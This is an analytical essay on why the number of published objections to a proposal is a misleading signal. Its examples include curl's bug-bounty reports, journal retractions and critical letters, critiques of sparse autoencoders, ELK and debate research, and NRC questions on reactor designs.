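In machine learning, critics of published work often get little reward. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the large conferences should create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for peer-reviewed papers that challenge earlier ones. They describe a researcher who found that the evidence for a new training algorithm rested on a comparison with a badly tuned alternative. The researcher said that the community would not value a paper about the problem, and documented it only on Twitter. In another case, a critique of a well-known paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal but received 2% as many citations as the original.

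Other objections are public but hard to find. The paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Someone who counts only conference papers will miss such comments and infer a lower p than someone who includes social media.

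Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on criticism after publication. Their examples are also all objections that became known, so they cannot show how many stayed unknown. Conferences sometimes accept critiques, and one that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques are harder to get through review because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and a few have ties to it.

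A special conference track for refutations could encourage nitpicking or publish mistaken ones. One research team revised the claims in its refutation after finding errors in its own experiments. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set a precedent for a special track when it created one for datasets and benchmarks after deciding that researchers had too little incentive to work on them. If conferences did the same for refutations, the number published would probably jump in the first year, even though the papers under criticism would be no worse than before.

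Some criticism never leaves the organisation where it arises. A researcher at an AI company may point out a flaw in a proposal, informally or in an internal review, and a colleague may fix it before anyone outside reads the proposal. The objection is then missing from the public count, but the version outsiders read no longer has the flaw. If the company shelves the idea instead, outsiders learn about neither the idea nor the objection, and somebody else may later propose the same idea and draw the same objection. Outsiders can't easily tell how often either happens.

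Authors also drop ideas without telling anyone. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, an entrant described "fumbling down (what seem to be) blind alleys". Each was presumably an idea in which the entrant had found a flaw, and unless it was written up, it added nothing to the count of proposals or objections. ARC's published list of counterexamples let entrants test their ideas before submitting them. Such a list can reduce the number of later objections by improving what people submit, even if their ideas are no better than before.

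The same comments show how objections can be held back for a time. One reader asked whether the proposals were public or meant to stay private, and another looked forward to seeing them with the counterexamples. If an organiser publishes everything after the deadline, several weeks of objections appear at once.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

Software projects show more clearly what happens when the incentives change. Many run bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders who report security flaws. curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, started one in April 2019 with HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme would close on 31 January 2026. Researchers had by then earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or a little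 over $1,100 per vulnerability.

Stenberg closed the programme because of the volume of poor reports, many of them "AI slop" written with language models. AI makes it easy to write a report that looks serious, but the curl team still had to check each one. In *Daniel's week, January 16, 2026*, Stenberg described seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none was a vulnerability.

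The table tracks the reports through the changes, based on that announcement and four later posts: *curl security moves again* (2026), *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), *The pressure* (2026) and *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

| Period | Payment | Where reports went | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
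| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower | Not given |
| March to May 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025, more than one a day by May | 15–16% in April |
| July 2026 | No | Closed | None accepted | None |

The share of reports that were valid in earlier years is uncertain. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week, December 20, 2024* that only about 7% of submissions were valid, at a time when about two submissions arrived each week.

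If money had been attracting the reports, we would expect the drop in February. But curl moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg thought the move might explain part of the drop. HackerOne's figures are also evidence against money as the whole explanation. The numbers for Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties, were flat or falling slightly while curl's rose sharply.

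In March, curl went back to HackerOne without restoring the payments. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team confirmed at least three times as large a share of them, which implies at least six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities per month. *High-Quality Chaos* notes that almost every report now involved AI, but that most were very good. The most likely explanation is that better tools had made flaws so much easier to find and describe that confirmed reports rose despite the loss of the bounty. The tools raise both the chance of finding a flaw and the chance of reporting it, and curl's figures do not show how much each effect contributed.

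Curl's code is unlikely to have become six times worse in a few months. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. A change in the tools could affect all of these projects at once, whereas it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many separate programs had got worse at the same time.

The maintainers were exhausted and refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. They expected a backlog in August, so they postponed their next release by two weeks. A monthly chart of reports would therefore show zero for July and perhaps a surge in August, but the zero would be little evidence that the software had become more secure.

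curl at least has a team that decides which reports are real, and its policy is to publish the invalid ones too. A hundred reports at the 2025 rate contained fewer than five vulnerabilities, while a hundred at the April 2026 rate contained about fifteen. Nobody gives such rulings on objections to alignment proposals. If AI made those objections equally cheap to write, outsiders would see the number rise but would not know which of the two situations they were in.

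### Bounties across many programmes

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne that disclosed their payments, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of opening. After that, discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme would receive about a quarter as many reports in week 32 as in week one. Later bugs earned higher rewards on average, but each researcher's chance of finding another fell faster than the rewards rose.

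New programmes also drew people away from old ones. Depending on the statistical model, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports to each existing programme that month, though the effect was smaller for older programmes. A prize for work on one alignment problem could similarly reduce the number of objections to other proposals.

In three of the four models, programmes that paid more received more reports. In the fourth, which controlled for fixed differences between programmes, the effect was not significant. Maillart and colleagues treated each programme's average bounty as constant, so their results cannot show what happens when a programme raises or cuts its payments. A company that is famous or has many flaws might both pay well and attract many researchers.

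Reputation is also an incentive. Some programmes offer no money, and Maillart and colleagues note that a rare or critical find can make a researcher's career. Striking objections earn more reputation than routine ones. If the same holds in alignment, p will be higher for a counterexample that defeats a whole class of proposals than for a small technical fault.

### Are growing retractions a good sign?

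Scientific journals have a much longer record of published criticism. Retractions, which withdraw published papers, rose sharply in the two decades before 2013, and many people took this as evidence that misconduct was increasing. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued that researchers and editors had become better at finding bad papers and more willing to retract them.

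Most of his data came from the Web of Science, a database covering more than a century of publications. He also used figures from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles allegations of misconduct in research funded by the federal health department. The table shows which figures he divided by which.

| Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retractions | All records in the database | Rose about 20% a year from 1980 |
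| Errata | All records in the database | No significant growth from 1980 |
| Journals that retracted a paper | All journals | Rose more than 20 times as fast as the share issuing corrections, 1992–2012 |
| Retractions | Journals that retracted a paper | Rose less than 1% a year |
| Findings of misconduct | Completed ORI investigations | No increase, 1994–2011 |

Fanelli reasoned that if researchers were cutting more corners, minor errors should have increased at least as fast as serious ones, but errata had stayed level. More journals were retracting papers, but the number of retractions per retracting journal had barely risen. Allegations and queries to the US Office of Research Integrity nearly doubled, but its investigations were no more likely to find misconduct. He concluded that the system for catching misconduct had grown stronger, and that there was little evidence that misconduct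 had increased.

The number of retractions per retracting journal is weaker evidence than it looks. Retractions are rare, so most journals that retract anything in a year retract just one paper. Suppose journals are all alike and retractions follow a Poisson distribution. If the average rises tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2 retractions per journal per year, the share of journals with at least one retraction rises from 2% to 18%, but the average among those journals rises only from 1.01 to 1.10. A tenfold increase in misconduct could therefore produce the same pattern as a tenfold increase in willingness to retract. Real journals differ in size and policy, but the comparison is still weak evidence for either explanation over the other.

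The errata are better evidence, because they record related mistakes that journals had long been willing to correct. But Fanelli did not examine what the errata said, so he could not rule out that the errors had become more or less serious. He also acknowledged that the ORI can process only a limited number of cases and that subtler forms of bias might be increasing.

Other studies from the same period support parts of his account. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, found that papers published up to 2002 took an average of about 50 months to be retracted, compared with 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster, but some of the difference exists because the slowest retractions of recent papers had not happened yet. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* attributes a substantial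 part of the rise in retractions to repeat offenders and the growth of publishing. Retractions still increased dramatically after adjustment for both, which could reflect either more misconduct or a greater willingness to retract.

*A systematic review of ENT retractions* examined 225 retracted papers on ear, nose and throat medicine from 1992 to 2023. Prominent journals were slower to retract papers. If closer scrutiny explained the rise in retractions, one would expect these journals to be faster, since they have more readers, but the delay could have other causes. According to the review, there is still no consensus on whether bad papers have become more common or just easier to detect.

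Retractions have also grown far beyond the numbers Fanelli studied. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports more than 10,000 in 2023, over 8,000 of them from a clean-up at one publisher, Hindawi. Hindawi had also published those papers, so the spike reflects both the large number of bad papers that got through and the publisher's decision to remove them.

Even now, many complaints lead to no correction. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of them. Some of the complaints may have been wrong. But if journals began to act on twice as many, corrections would double even if the number of bad papers stayed the same.

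### When p cancels out

The number of published objections is p times the number of flaws found, so a constant p cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. For example, if reviewers find 10 flaws in the first year, 8 in the second and 6.4 in the third, a p of 0.5 gives 5, 4 and 3.2 published objections, and a p of 0.2 gives 2, 1.6 and 1.3. Both counts fall by 20% a year, so an observer can recover the trend in flaws found without knowing p. But smaller counts are noisier, so the trend takes longer to become clear when p is low.

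If p rose from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.625, perhaps because writing got easier, the published count would be 4 in all three years and wouldn't show the fall in flaws found. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.32 while reviewers kept finding 10 flaws a year, the count would drop from 5 to 4 to 3.2, as it did in the first example.

The same condition applies to a comparison of two proposals in the same year. If only one proposal's critics can win a prize, p no longer cancels. Even if p is constant for each kind of flaw, it may not cancel if it differs between kinds, because the mix of flaws that reviewers find can change. If some published objections are false, their share must also stay constant, which it did not at curl.

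Some incentives change on a known date, such as when a bounty ends or a contest deadline passes. Comparing rates of new objections within the period before or after that date is safer than comparing them across it. AI writing tools spread gradually, so there is no single date at which to split the record.

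## Why popular proposals collect more objections

People have to read a proposal before they can find fault with it, so the number of objections it draws depends partly on how much of the field's attention it gets. If researchers shift review hours from one proposal to another, the counts will change even if the total hours stay the same.

Suppose a field spends 40 researcher-years annually reviewing two proposals, A and B. Each proposal has 40 flaws, a researcher who spends a year on a proposal has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw in it, and reviewers publish half the flaws they find. The table compares an even split of effort with the split in a year when A is fashionable.

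| | Effort on A | Effort on B | Objections to A | Objections to B | Field total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 | 20 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| A in fashion | 36 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |

When A is popular, it receives nearly eight times as many objections as B, although both have the same number of flaws. B would need about 300 flaws to receive as many objections as A. The total across the field falls slightly because A's extra reviewers often duplicate each other's findings. Someone watching only the total would probably miss the shift toward A.

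Reviewers from different disciplines notice different flaws, so the objections a proposal collects also depend on who reviews it. A proposal popular mainly with machine learning engineers may have philosophical problems that go unnoticed.

### Evidence from scientific journals

Nobody keeps a record of who reads which alignment proposals. Scientific papers at least have citation counts, which are a rough measure of attention.

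*The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) analysed 762,355 citations from 15,731 articles in the *Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists labelled 15,000 citations by hand, marking a citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate earlier work, a disagreement with it or an inconsistency. A program trained on these labels classified the rest. About 2.4% of all citations were negative, and 7.1% of the 146,891 cited papers received at least one negative citation.

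The criticised papers had a higher median number of citations than the others. Exposure could explain part of this. If every citation had a 2.4% chance of being negative, regardless of the paper's quality, a paper with one citation in the journal would have a 2.4% chance of drawing criticism, a paper with ten would have a 22% chance, and a paper with thirty would have a 52% chance.

Critics were also more likely to work in the same discipline as the people they criticised and to be their co-authors, or co-authors of their co-authors, but less likely to work within 150 miles of them. Catalini and colleagues suggest that criticising a local colleague in print may have bad social consequences, or that people who work near each other may give their criticism in person. The study covers one journal, although a small check of mathematics papers in another journal found a similar rate of negative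 citations, 1.7%.

In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) looked at a more explicit kind of criticism. Many journals publish short letters written to criticise a recent paper. They collected over 3,000 of these letters from *Nature*, *Science*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *Physical Review Letters* and the related journals *Physical Review A* to *E*. The paper is still a preprint, and their institute listed no journal version in July 2026.

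The team ranked each criticised paper by its citations in the three years after publication, compared with papers from the same journal, field and period. If letters criticised papers at random, the average target would be at about the 50th percentile. The actual average was 67.7 in PNAS and 54.2 in *Physical Review Letters*, with the other journals in between. The PNAS figure is somewhat uncertain, because only 65% of the PNAS letters the team checked by hand were valid examples of criticism.

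Attention is one of several causes of objections, since citations explained little of which papers drew letters. Chen and colleagues fitted models that used citations alone to predict whether a paper would receive a letter. They measured the fit with Nagelkerke R², which is 0 if citations do not improve the prediction and 1 if they predict perfectly. The highest value was 0.183, for *PNAS*, compared with 0.030 for *Physical Review Letters* and 0.013 for *Physical Review A* to *E*.

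Attention could have a large average effect despite a poor fit. If being widely read raised a paper's chance of drawing a letter from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, that would be a tenfold increase, but the best guess for any single paper would still be that it would receive no letter.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a good test case in alignment, because they became popular quickly and then drew a series of critical results. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates each list of activations, x, as a weighted sum:

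x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current text. Training rewards an accurate approximation but keeps most z values at zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call these directions features and try to label each one, for example as "legal terminology", by looking at the texts that activate it.

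A sparse autoencoder is only a tool, but people have based ambitious proposals on it. Some hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check for safety properties, such as never lying.

After promising results on small models in 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and others released ready-made ones for open models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the method.

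Early interest in sparse autoencoders produced few objections about their practical usefulness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) knew of only two earlier studies that had found them unhelpful on a practical task. Many researchers had been working on how accurately sparse autoencoders approximate a model's activations, which is easier to measure than usefulness. A method can therefore be popular for some time before many people test the claims that made it popular.

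### The critical results of 2025

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. They used 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training examples. For the first two conditions, they simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data, and found that adding sparse autoencoders to the options did not improve the average result. For the other two, they compared a sparse autoencoder directly with logistic regression, a standard classifier, and the sparse autoencoder did not help there either.

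*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team repeatedly found promising results that disappeared when they built stronger baselines, the ordinary methods used for comparison.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, including some that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe that used the model's activations directly was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one sparse autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

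The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. They still saw some use in the method, which had helped them notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. A probe could have learned those differences instead of harmful intent.

The other two critical results were about how to interpret the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions with random weights, which had learned little or nothing. A second language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the predictions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, so a high average score is not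 enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of sparse autoencoders were trained on the same model and data, with only the random starting values changed. Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other and counted the feature as shared if the two were similar enough. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. In a smaller model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features did not appear in any of eight others. Many of the unmatched features still had clear interpretations.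 Paulo and Belrose concluded that a sparse autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Scrutiny continued in 2026 with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues), which tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations created from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their approximations accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common.

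When trained on real language models, autoencoders with some components kept random or close to random did about as well as normal ones on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) continue the debate about how to test sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described his DeepMind team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work they could test on practical tasks.

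In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate several claims that people had often treated as one. A feature may have a clear meaning or be useful for controlling a model without being part of how the model normally works. They also warn against reading too much into some comparisons. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a direct method scored 84.5 and a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

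The hope that sparse autoencoders could produce a complete and unique list of features now looks weak. Support is stronger for using them to explore a model, suggest hypotheses and find problems in datasets, although simpler methods can sometimes also do these jobs.

### Which criticisms reveal flaws?

Paulo and Belrose found a real problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features. Popularity may have made the experiment more likely, but it did not cause autoencoders to learn different features. A change in design may have made the problem worse, since they found that TopK autoencoders were less consistent than an older type, even with the same number of active features.

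Heap and colleagues' result is mainly an objection to a way of evaluating sparse autoencoders. It weakens earlier evidence in favour of the autoencoders, but it does not show that their features are meaningless. A tally that counted it as a flaw in the autoencoders would be misleading.

The probing results are more disputed. In a discussion of DeepMind's post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not help a probe generalize to new kinds of examples. The experiment therefore tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, not whether the autoencoder found the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that their change of mind rested on many results, including other failed applications and known defects in the features. They also thought the large gap between the two kinds of probe was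 a bad sign.

Marks argues convincingly that this experiment alone cannot show why sparse autoencoders did badly. The result is still a valid objection for someone who wants to detect harmful requests, because a simpler method worked better. Kantamneni and colleagues' results support the same practical conclusion on many more tasks. But the two studies are not fully independent, since they share two authors and both test probing, so it would be a mistake to count them as evidence of two separate flaws.

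DeepMind's suggestion that the field had over-invested could apply only to a widely used method. It may be good advice about how researchers should spend their time, but it does not identify an additional flaw.

Interest in sparse autoencoders also made them easier to criticise. Kantamneni and colleagues could test autoencoders that other teams had released. Many of the method's critics were close to it, like the critics in the immunology study. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who contributed to both probing studies, had helped develop widely used types of sparse autoencoder, and Kantamneni's team had wanted the method to succeed.

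Flaws in less exciting methods can attract much less notice. A commenter in the same discussion recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes often relied on accidental patterns in the data, and that the directions the probes found were no use for steering a model. These results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, so a count of papers devoted to criticising each method would have missed them.

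### Proposals that people stop working on

A proposal can also have a low count because people have stopped working on it. Suppose review effort on the proposal with 40 flaws falls from 20 researcher-years to 10 and then to 2. If the authors repair every flaw that reviewers find, the number of published objections will fall from 3.6 to 1.6 and then to 0.3. About 29 of the original 40 flaws will remain, even though the falling count looks like rapid convergence.

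Alignment researchers disagree about what it means when people leave a line of work such as ELK or debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. On one view, someone who spends a few months on ELK may learn why it is so hard, correctly see that they are making no progress, and switch problems. Someone who works on debate for as long may produce a few small results and mistake them for progress on the main problem.

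Others think this gives the theoretical objections too much credit. An objection may show that a method fails in the worst case without showing that it fails on the AI systems people build. Researchers who drop a method at the first serious obstacle would never learn whether it works on those systems. People who take this view cite later experiments related to ELK and debate as evidence that imperfect methods can still improve. They also accept that work may end for reasons unrelated to the objections, such as a lack of time for experiments.

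Neither side has figures for how many people left or why. The objection rate would fall whether researchers left because they found a fatal flaw or because they ran out of time, so it would not settle the matter. Interviewing former researchers or trying again to solve the problems that stopped them would be more informative.

New objections can also appear long after a proposal first attracts attention. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result for ELK came out in 2026, more than four years after ARC's original report. Even if few objections had appeared in between, that would not have shown that all the important ones had been found.

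### Does attention cause the objections?

The journal studies show that papers that get more attention also get more criticism. Chen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that more readers means more chances for somebody to notice a problem. They also consider that editors may prefer to publish letters about well-known papers, which would raise the publication probability. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern appears in journals with different policies, but they had no data on rejected letters.

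A better proposal could also draw more objections because it attracts more attention. Suppose a promising proposal has 20 flaws and gets 60 researcher-years of review, while a weaker one has 40 flaws and gets only eight. If each researcher-year has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, and half of the flaws found are published, the promising proposal will draw about 4.5 objections and the weaker one about 1.5, even though the weaker one has twice as many flaws.

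Bold claims are a confounder because they can attract readers and also give them more to criticise. The hope of listing every feature in a model brought attention to sparse autoencoders, but it was also easier to refute than the modest claim that they sometimes suggest useful hypotheses. Some of the relation between popularity and objections may therefore come from the claims themselves. Similarly, criticised papers in PNAS drew on a wider range of fields than other papers with similar citation counts, so attention does not fully explain which papers get criticised.

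Objections might also attract readers. This is a particular problem for Chen and colleagues' main comparison. They counted citations over three years, but PNAS requires critical letters within six months of publication, so many of those citations must have come after the letter. To check whether criticism affects later attention, they compared criticised papers with similar ones that had the same number of citations when the letter appeared. Over the next three years, citation growth did not differ significantly in four of the five groups of journals. In the fifth, criticised papers gained slightly more, but the evidence was weak.

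This suggests that critical letters do little to increase a paper's popularity, perhaps partly because few people see them. Only about 10–15% of the papers that later cited a criticised paper also cited the letter, and the share fell over time. Objections in alignment may have a larger effect, because some appear on the same websites as the proposals and reach many of the same readers. For example, LessWrong's editors featured DeepMind's post reporting negative results.

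### Comparing proposals of equal popularity

Comparing proposals that have received similar amounts of attention reduces its effect on objection counts. If the two proposals in the quality example had each received 20 researcher-years of review, the better one would have drawn 1.8 objections and the weaker one 3.6, so ranking them by objection count would have given the right order.

This kind of matching made a large difference in Catalini and colleagues' study. At first, papers that had received a negative citation seemed to lose citations much faster than other papers. The researchers then paired 7,741 of the 10,405 criticised papers with uncriticised ones of similar age and earlier citation counts. Most of the difference disappeared, leaving only a small decline that began eight or more years later. But about a quarter of the criticised papers had no suitable match. This problem could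 be worse in alignment, where there are far fewer proposals and the most popular may have nothing comparable to be matched with.

Researchers who compare equally popular proposals should measure popularity before the objections appear. Otherwise, they might match a proposal that became well known because of a damaging criticism with one that became well known because it worked. Equally popular proposals may also receive different amounts of review. A thousand people may use one method without checking its assumptions, while a few specialists spend months trying to break another.

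Comparing proposals that received equal attention can still mislead when popularity depends on quality. Suppose one research group has written proposals with 10, 20 and 30 flaws, and another has written proposals with 30, 40 and 50. Readers can roughly judge quality and spend more time on better proposals. The only two proposals with equal attention will then be the first group's worst and the second group's best, which have 30 flaws each. They will draw about the same number of objections, so the groups will look equally good, even though the first group's proposals average 20 flaws and the second group's average 40. The matched counts compare those two proposals fairly, but they are weak evidence of which group does better work.

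## How many objections mature engineering designs receive

Whether a hundred objections to a proposal are a bad sign depends on how many a sound proposal would have received from the same reviewers.

A likelihood ratio shows how much the base rate matters. It is the probability of seeing some evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alternative is true. Suppose an unsound design draws many objections with probability 0.95, and a sound one with probability 0.90. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. We multiply our starting odds by this ratio, so someone who began with even odds that the design was unsound would now put them at about 1.06 to 1, a probability of about 51%. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% would take about 41 independent pieces of evidence this weak, and objections to a single proposal are rarely independent.

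In this example, few objections are more informative than many. A sound design has a 10% chance of drawing few objections and an unsound one has a 5% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of soundness, which raises a 50% probability of soundness to 67%. But few objections would appear in only 7.5% of cases. If nobody reads either design, both draw few objections almost every time, and the ratio falls to 1.

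These probabilities are invented. Estimating the real ones for alignment would require a set of proposals already known to be sound or unsound, and nobody has one for advanced AI. But engineering regulators review designs that later get built, and some publish their questions. Their records give at least a rough idea of how much criticism a workable design attracts.

### Questions about nuclear reactors

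The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a standard reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. Companies that want to build a plant can then refer to the certified design in their own applications. The NRC's engineers review the designer's application and send a request for additional information (RAI) when they need more to resolve a safety or environmental issue that the application doesn't adequately address, according to the NRC's *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the NuScale US600 Design*. The designer's answers become part of the application.

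The table uses figures from *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) by the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US nuclear industry. The institute took the RAI counts from public NRC records up to November 2017, and the costs from a 2015 letter from the NRC's chairman to a senator. The last column is one divided by the other.

| Design | Submitted | Outcome | RAIs | Review cost (millions of 2017 dollars) | RAIs per million dollars |
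|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1987 | Certified 1997 | 2,317 | 32.1 | 72 |
| System 80+ | 1989 | Certified 1997 | 532 | 24.1 | 22 |
| AP600 | 1992 | Certified 1999 | 5,005 | 41.0 | 122 |
| AP1000 | 2002 | Certified 2011 | 7,022 | 55.4 | 127 |
| ESBWR | 2005 | Certified 2014 | 7,345 | 78.4 | 94 |
| U.S. EPR | 2007 | Suspended 2015 | 8,055 | 90.6 | 89 |
| US-APWR | 2007 | Still under review in 2017 | 9,044 | 94.8 | 95 |

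The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sent 5,005 questions about the AP600 reactor design and certified it. The five certified designs drew between 532 and 7,345 questions, so a count anywhere in that range is compatible with approval.

The ABWR and System 80+ are particularly useful to compare because the same agency reviewed them over nearly the same years and certified them in the same month. The ABWR drew more than four times as many questions, but its review cost only a third more, so differences in effort don't explain most of the gap.

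The regulator asked 40% more questions about the AP1000 than about the AP600, even though the AP1000 is an enlarged version of the AP600 and the regulator had just spent seven years on the earlier design. The AP1000 figure covers a later amendment as well as the original certification, which probably accounts for some of the increase. Relative to cost, the two designs received almost the same number of questions, at 122 and 127 per million dollars.

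Dividing the number of questions by cost removes much of the upward trend. The US-APWR drew 81% more questions than the AP600, but 22% fewer per million dollars. Without System 80+, the highest count is 3.9 times the lowest, while the highest rate per million dollars is only 1.8 times the lowest. With System 80+ included, the highest rate is nearly six times the lowest.

Cost is an imperfect measure of effort here because each question adds to the cost, since staff have to write it and assess the answer. If every question cost $10,000 to handle and the review had no other expenses, every design would receive exactly 100 questions per million dollars, however good or bad it was. A stable ratio is therefore weak evidence that the designs had similar numbers of flaws.

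The US-APWR rate is also unreliable, because the cost figure stops at April 2015 while the question count runs to November 2017. The staff had limited their work on the design at the applicant's request, but any questions they asked after April 2015 are counted without their cost.

### Why the counts rose

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which wanted lighter reviews, blamed the rise on the reviewers. It argued that newer designs were safer, that the regulations had changed too little to explain the extra questions, and that applicants modelled their applications on ones the NRC had recently approved. In its view, the staff had started to ask for more than they needed to decide whether a design met the rules. It complained that they used RAIs to request information already in the application, even after agreeing that it was there, and to make applicants repeat the same information in several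 places.

If the institute is right, questions roughly quadrupled while the designs were improving. But its argument depends on the quality of applications having stayed about the same, which it inferred from the industry's quality assurance programmes and did not measure.

The regulator puts more of the responsibility on applicants. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) looks back at the review of a small reactor from the company NuScale. When NuScale applied in December 2016, it hadn't finished the required piping design or important tests of some new safety features. It did this work during the review, so the staff had to examine new material and sometimes re-examine old material. The NRC says incomplete information had caused similar difficulties in other reviews.

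The NRC was assessing its own performance, so it also had an interest in the answer. But it conceded part of the industry's case, acknowledging that reviewers did not always know how much their area mattered to the plant's overall safety and sometimes sent formal questions when another way of getting the information would have worked better.

Both sides therefore accept that some questions revealed nothing wrong with the reactor. They disagree about how many, and the RAI totals can't show who is right, because an overcautious reviewer and an unfinished application would each increase those totals.

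### When audits took the place of questions

The NRC can also learn about a design through an audit, in which its staff examine the company's internal documents and talk to its engineers. They then ask the company to submit formally only what the decision requires. Starting in 2015 with the APR1400, a Korean design, the staff relied more on audits to speed up reviews and send fewer RAIs. The table compares reviews before and after this change, using the Nuclear Energy Institute's totals as of November 2017, when the APR1400 and NuScale reviews were still unfinished.

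| Design | Years of review | RAIs | Audits | RAIs per year | Audits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBWR | 9.1 | 7,345 | 33 | 807 | 3.6 |
| U.S. EPR | 7.2 | 8,055 | 50 | 1,119 | 6.9 |
| APR1400 | 2.9 | 2,378 | 29 | 820 | 10 |
| NuScale | 0.9 | 1,111 | 22 | 1,234 | 24 |

Audits clearly became more frequent. The fall in RAIs is harder to see, because the lower totals come from shorter periods and the yearly rates are no lower than before. But reviewers do most of their work early, so an unfinished review's yearly rate is likely to be higher than its final average.

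NuScale's own forecast provides a better comparison. Before it applied, the company estimated how requests for additional information (RAIs) would build up, based on earlier reviews and adjusted for differences such as its simpler design and shorter schedule. By the end of 2017, the actual number was well below the forecast. NuScale had an interest in the result, but it made the forecast in advance and compared the forecast and actual counts at the same stage of the review.

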